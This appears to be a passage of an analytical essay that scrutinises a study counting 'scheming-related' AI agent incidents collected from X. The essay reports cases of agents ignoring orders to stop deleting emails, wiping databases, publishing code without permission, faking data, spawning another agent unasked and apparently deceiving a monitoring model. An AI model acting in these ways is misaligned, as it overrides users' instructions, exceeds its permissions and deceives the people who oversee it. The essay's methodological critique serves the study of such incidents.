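- Someone may have doctored the screenshot. The scoring model therefore rejects promotions, scams, memes and jokes, where fakes are more common, and judges whether the evidence is plausible.
- The user may have lied or exaggerated about the context. The model lowers the score if the context is unclear or the user's own prompting could explain the behavior.
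- The AI may simply have made a mistake. When in doubt, the model is to assume that it did.
- The output may come from a laboratory test. The model flags these so that the researchers can remove them, though they admit that it misses some.

All four remedies rely on instructions to a language model that sees only the post. The model can catch an obvious joke, but if a forger edits an answer in the browser and adds a dull caption, the post contains almost no sign of forgery. The researchers investigated the background of some incidents themselves, and they recommend contacting the poster if a particular use of the data requires more certainty.

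The model also doesn't always follow its prompt, which calls for a score of 0 if a post has no transcript. One incident in the paper, about an agent that published malicious software packages, came from a post without one. The researchers point this out and consider the case authentic.

Several of the published examples depend on what an AI said about itself. One agent recommended a design that kept it at the center of a system, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. Another said it had faked data "so you'd stop being angry". A model that tends to agree with people may confess to whatever motive a user suggests, so a confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, even when the screenshot is authentic. The faked data is better evidence of misbehavior, if the screenshot shows it.

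### The check on 52 posts

The researchers tested the scoring by having two expert reviewers and nine language models apply the rubric to 52 posts. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus.

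This doesn't mean Opus is a better judge than a person. The consensus was usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, which is easier to agree with than one person's score because averaging smooths out individual quirks. Part of Opus's lead may also be luck, since the researchers chose it because it scored highest of the nine on these same posts.

The check was also far too small to reveal how many of the 895 high scores were wrong. Even if all of them were wrong, the model would have misjudged only about one in 205 of the posts it read, so a random sample of 52 posts would contain 0.25 mistakes on average. The researchers picked the 52 to include both relevant and irrelevant examples, which tests whether the model can tell them apart, but not how often it errs when most posts are irrelevant.

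Above all, the reviewers and the model judged how posts looked without knowing whether the events had happened. A skillful forgery should get a high score from all of them, which would increase their agreement. It would be more informative to pick 100 of the 698 incidents at random, ask the users for logs or shared links, and report how many they could support.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which describes a pilot comparison of AI and expert ratings, reports that AI raters occasionally invent details and can cluster their scores in a narrow range. Because 516 incidents scored exactly at the threshold, a slightly stricter scorer could have produced a much lower total.

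### Duplicate and dependent reports

One event can generate many posts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails from its user's inbox, ignoring several orders to stop. That story accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts, or one in eight.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicates in three steps. Their software compared short summaries of the posts and grouped those with similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped a little, which left 690 groups.

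The last step was a review of every group with three or more posts. For example, the software had grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, although each described a different user's loss. After these corrections, the total was 698. The researchers call this a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

The review seems to have added some duplicates too. It split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but according to the study's descriptions, two of the posts reported the same deleted database and two reported the same wiped codebase. The fifth was a round-up of destructive actions by several agents. The deleted database appears to be the one Fortune reported in July 2025, almost three months before the collection period began. So the study dates an incident by when someone posted about it, which may be long after it happened. A few errors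 like these hardly change a total of 698, and the researchers acknowledge that the true number of unique incidents could be slightly higher or lower.

Duplicates matter because independent reports strengthen a claim much more than copies do. Suppose a weak post has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, enough to raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 10% to 17%. Ten such independent posts would multiply the odds by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and raise that confidence to 99%, whereas ten reposts of one screenshot should leave it at 17%.

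Posts about different events can still depend on one another. Ten people may see the same viral screenshot and try to get their own version, as ChatGPT users did with the farewell messages, or ten forgers may copy a popular fake. Such posts are stronger evidence than one report but weaker than ten independent ones, and comparing their wording won't reveal the connection.

### Could fakes explain the fivefold rise?

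The researchers counted 65 incidents in the study's first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. Statistical tests practically rule out random fluctuation, but they can't detect a change in who posts or why.

A skeptic might say that the rise means nothing because many of the screenshots are fake. But if the share of false reports stays the same, it cancels out. Call that share f:

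growth in real incidents = [(1 - f) × 319] / [(1 - f) × 65] = 319 / 65 ≈ 4.9

If half the reports in each month were false, about 32 real incidents became about 160, and the growth is the same.

False reports could explain the whole rise only if real incidents did not grow at all. The first month had at most 65 real incidents, so at least 254 of the last month's 319 reports (80%) would have to be false. If half of the first month's reports were false, that share would be 90%. If real incidents grew in line with related posts, to about 111, then 65% of the last month's reports would have to be false to explain the rest of the rise.

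Forgery on that scale seems unlikely. Many of the listed incidents are complaints from programmers that an agent deleted files or published code without permission, and few people would bother to invent those. The share of fakes may well have risen in the final month, shortly after the launch of Moltbook, when alarming posts about agents were popular, but a jump from zero to 80% is hard to believe.

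The same arithmetic applies to honest misreadings, which could plausibly have risen more. A programmer who lost files might have posted about a bug in October but, after months of stories about disobedient agents, might have posted in March that the AI had ignored orders. The scoring model has instructions to disregard a user's alarm, but it often relies on the user's description of the orders.

### Wider use, new habits and imitation

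Even if every report were true, the models' tendency to misbehave might not have changed. Suppose, for illustration, that people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 49 million in the last. The rate would be 6.5 incidents per million tasks in both months. If the number of tasks had grown to 100 million, the rate would have fallen by half even though the number of incidents rose fivefold.

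Wider use probably explains much of the increase in incidents. The study notes that OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and that several new models for agents followed, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An agent with access to someone's files can do things that a chatbot can't, so a shift from chatbots to agents could increase the number of incidents without any change in the models. Comparing incidents with the volume of posts doesn't correct for this, because the posts also include jokes, complaints and general worry about AI.

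Reporting habits may have changed too. Someone who saw how much attention the deleted emails got would be more likely to save a screenshot of a similar mishap and post it. Others may have provoked their agents into misbehaving so that they had a story of their own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention increased use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, and don't claim to have shown that models became more inclined to scheme.

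Later figures from the same team support their caution. Their project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). In the 30 days to August 7, it counted an average of 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. June's average was 5.3, so the count must have fallen by about half between March and June before it nearly doubled in July.

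The original study estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month over its five months. If that had continued, June would have had roughly 1,200 incidents instead of 158. Models' tendency to deceive doesn't usually halve in the spring and double in July, so changes in use, attention or the observatory's methods probably explain much of the movement. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its statistics depend on how common AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems publicly.

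The headlines had also become more frightening. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) refers to systems "escaping users' control". According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory now applies the label "loss-of-control incident" to any case that clearly points to scheming or something close to it. That is nearly the same test the study used for a "scheming-related incident", but the study describes loss of control as a state in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

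Most of the cases are much milder. Eastern Eye describes one in which an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place. The agent apologized but couldn't restore the other person's position. The observatory says most incidents caused no significant harm, though a growing share involve severe deception or misalignment.

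### What hundreds of doubtful reports can establish

A large collection is strong evidence that a broad kind of behavior occurs. If each of the 698 incidents independently had only a 1% chance of being real, the chance that all were false would be 0.99^698, or about 0.1%. The true chance for each is surely much higher than 1%, so it would be unreasonable to doubt that AI agents sometimes do what their users have forbidden.

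This reasoning is much weaker for a narrow claim that only one or two posts support. The study's evidence of self-replication includes an agent called JARVIS that reportedly created another agent, VISION, without asking. Hundreds of posts about deleted files don't make that story more reliable. The same is true of a screenshot that appears to show Claude trying to deceive a second model, which summarizes Claude's reasoning for users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't verify that transcript and suggest testing the idea in an experiment.

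Collecting more reports also doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake. An agent that ignores an instruction may have pursued a different goal, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of the instruction. If observers regularly confuse the two, 698 reports can all be authentic and still not prove scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms they found, such as deleted databases, might have resulted from limited ability rather than a hidden aim.

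The study can't provide rates, because nobody counted the interactions in which an agent could have schemed and didn't. Its data also come only from X, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, since many people don't recognize such behavior or aren't allowed to post their employers' transcripts. This is a good argument that there were more incidents than the study found, because most mishaps at work probably never reach X, but it doesn't help estimate the rate per task.

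AI companies could measure that rate. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposed directly monitoring ordinary use, by customers and inside the companies, in ways that protect privacy. This would give companies the total number of tasks as well as the number of failures.

### What drug regulators do with unverified reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. Britain started the scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. People can report a mere suspicion, so the regulator can't be sure that any one report is right. It also has no count of people who took the drug without trouble, just as the observatory has no count of chatbot uses that went without trouble.

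Regulators get around the missing count by comparing reports with other reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

If 20% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 5% for other drugs, the ratio is 4. A popular drug gets more reports of every kind, so its popularity largely cancels out. Under a common rule, the ratio counts as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, if it is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

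The observatory could make a similar comparison, because its software already identifies the product and the type of action to find duplicates. If 20% of the reports about one coding agent involved deleted files, compared with 5% of those about others, someone should test that agent. The comparison could still mislead if one agent's users mostly work with files and another's mostly write emails.

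Specialists also grade how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction in a particular patient. A widely used scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with separate categories for reports that lack information. The grade depends on the timing, on whether an illness or another drug could explain the reaction, and on whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. The case is stronger if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

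A screenshot with no information about settings would rarely deserve a grade above "possible", since the user's own instructions could explain the behavior equally well. A higher grade is easier to reach with a chatbot than with a drug. A doctor can seldom justify giving a patient a dangerous drug a second time, but anyone can run a prompt 300 times with memory off and 300 more with it on.

To confirm a signal, researchers need data that include people who had no reaction. In 1999, American authorities received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine, and recommended postponing its use. Researchers then compared babies who had the obstruction with babies who didn't, and confirmed the link. The risk was roughly one in 10,000. The 15 reports were enough to justify a pause, but researchers couldn't have calculated the risk from them alone.

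Publicity can also cause most of a surge in reports. After the manufacturer of the thyroid drug Eltroxin changed its inactive ingredients in 2007, New Zealand's regulator received more than 1,400 reports of side effects in 18 months, compared with 14 in the previous 30 years. News outlets had covered the story heavily, and tests found the right amount of the active drug in the new tablets. Many of those patients did feel ill, and few if any were lying. Given an increase that large, it seems publicity could easily produce a fivefold rise in posts about AI agents.

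Drug regulators have a large advantage over anyone collecting posts from X because they usually know who sent a report, and can ask the doctor for test results or what other medicines the patient takes.

### What counts as an incident in a database

Databases of AI incidents have different standards for inclusion, so an entry in one may mean much less than an entry in another. The AI Incident Database calls its numbered entries "a snapshot of what has been reported in the public record", so inclusion means that someone publicly reported an event. The word "allegedly" in a title, as in the entry on the matplotlib attack, indicates that the facts may be in dispute.

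Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries in that database for May, June and July 2026, fewer than half the observatory's total for July alone. The database draws heavily on news reports, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. They rightly consider this a bias toward dramatic stories, but a journalist may also have called the people involved in an incident that made the news.

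The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles and uses AI to classify them. The monitor distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) treats news coverage of the 698 cases as a single incident, with the AI-written explanation that "the harms are realized rather than merely potential". But the monitor classified one article about the same study as a hazard, because "no direct harm has been reported".

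The monitor did something similar with the July figures. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the observatory had said most incidents caused no significant harm. By this point, an unverified post on X has passed through a scoring model, a monthly total, a news article and a second AI classifier, and become part of a "direct and significant" harm on an intergovernmental website. None of these steps involved checking whether the event took place. The OECD does tell readers not to report the monitor's contents as the organisation's official view.

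METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much more selective, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case separately for how far the agent overstepped and how deceptive it was. A score for how well each case has been verified would also help readers of any of these collections.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch keeps a separate list of drone accidents that did not get a full investigation (AAIB, 2026). The entries are based largely on the operators' own accounts and appear under a notice that the accuracy of the information "cannot be assured". The observatory could publish its 516 lowest-scoring cases under the same kind of notice, and move a case out of that list when someone produces the logs.
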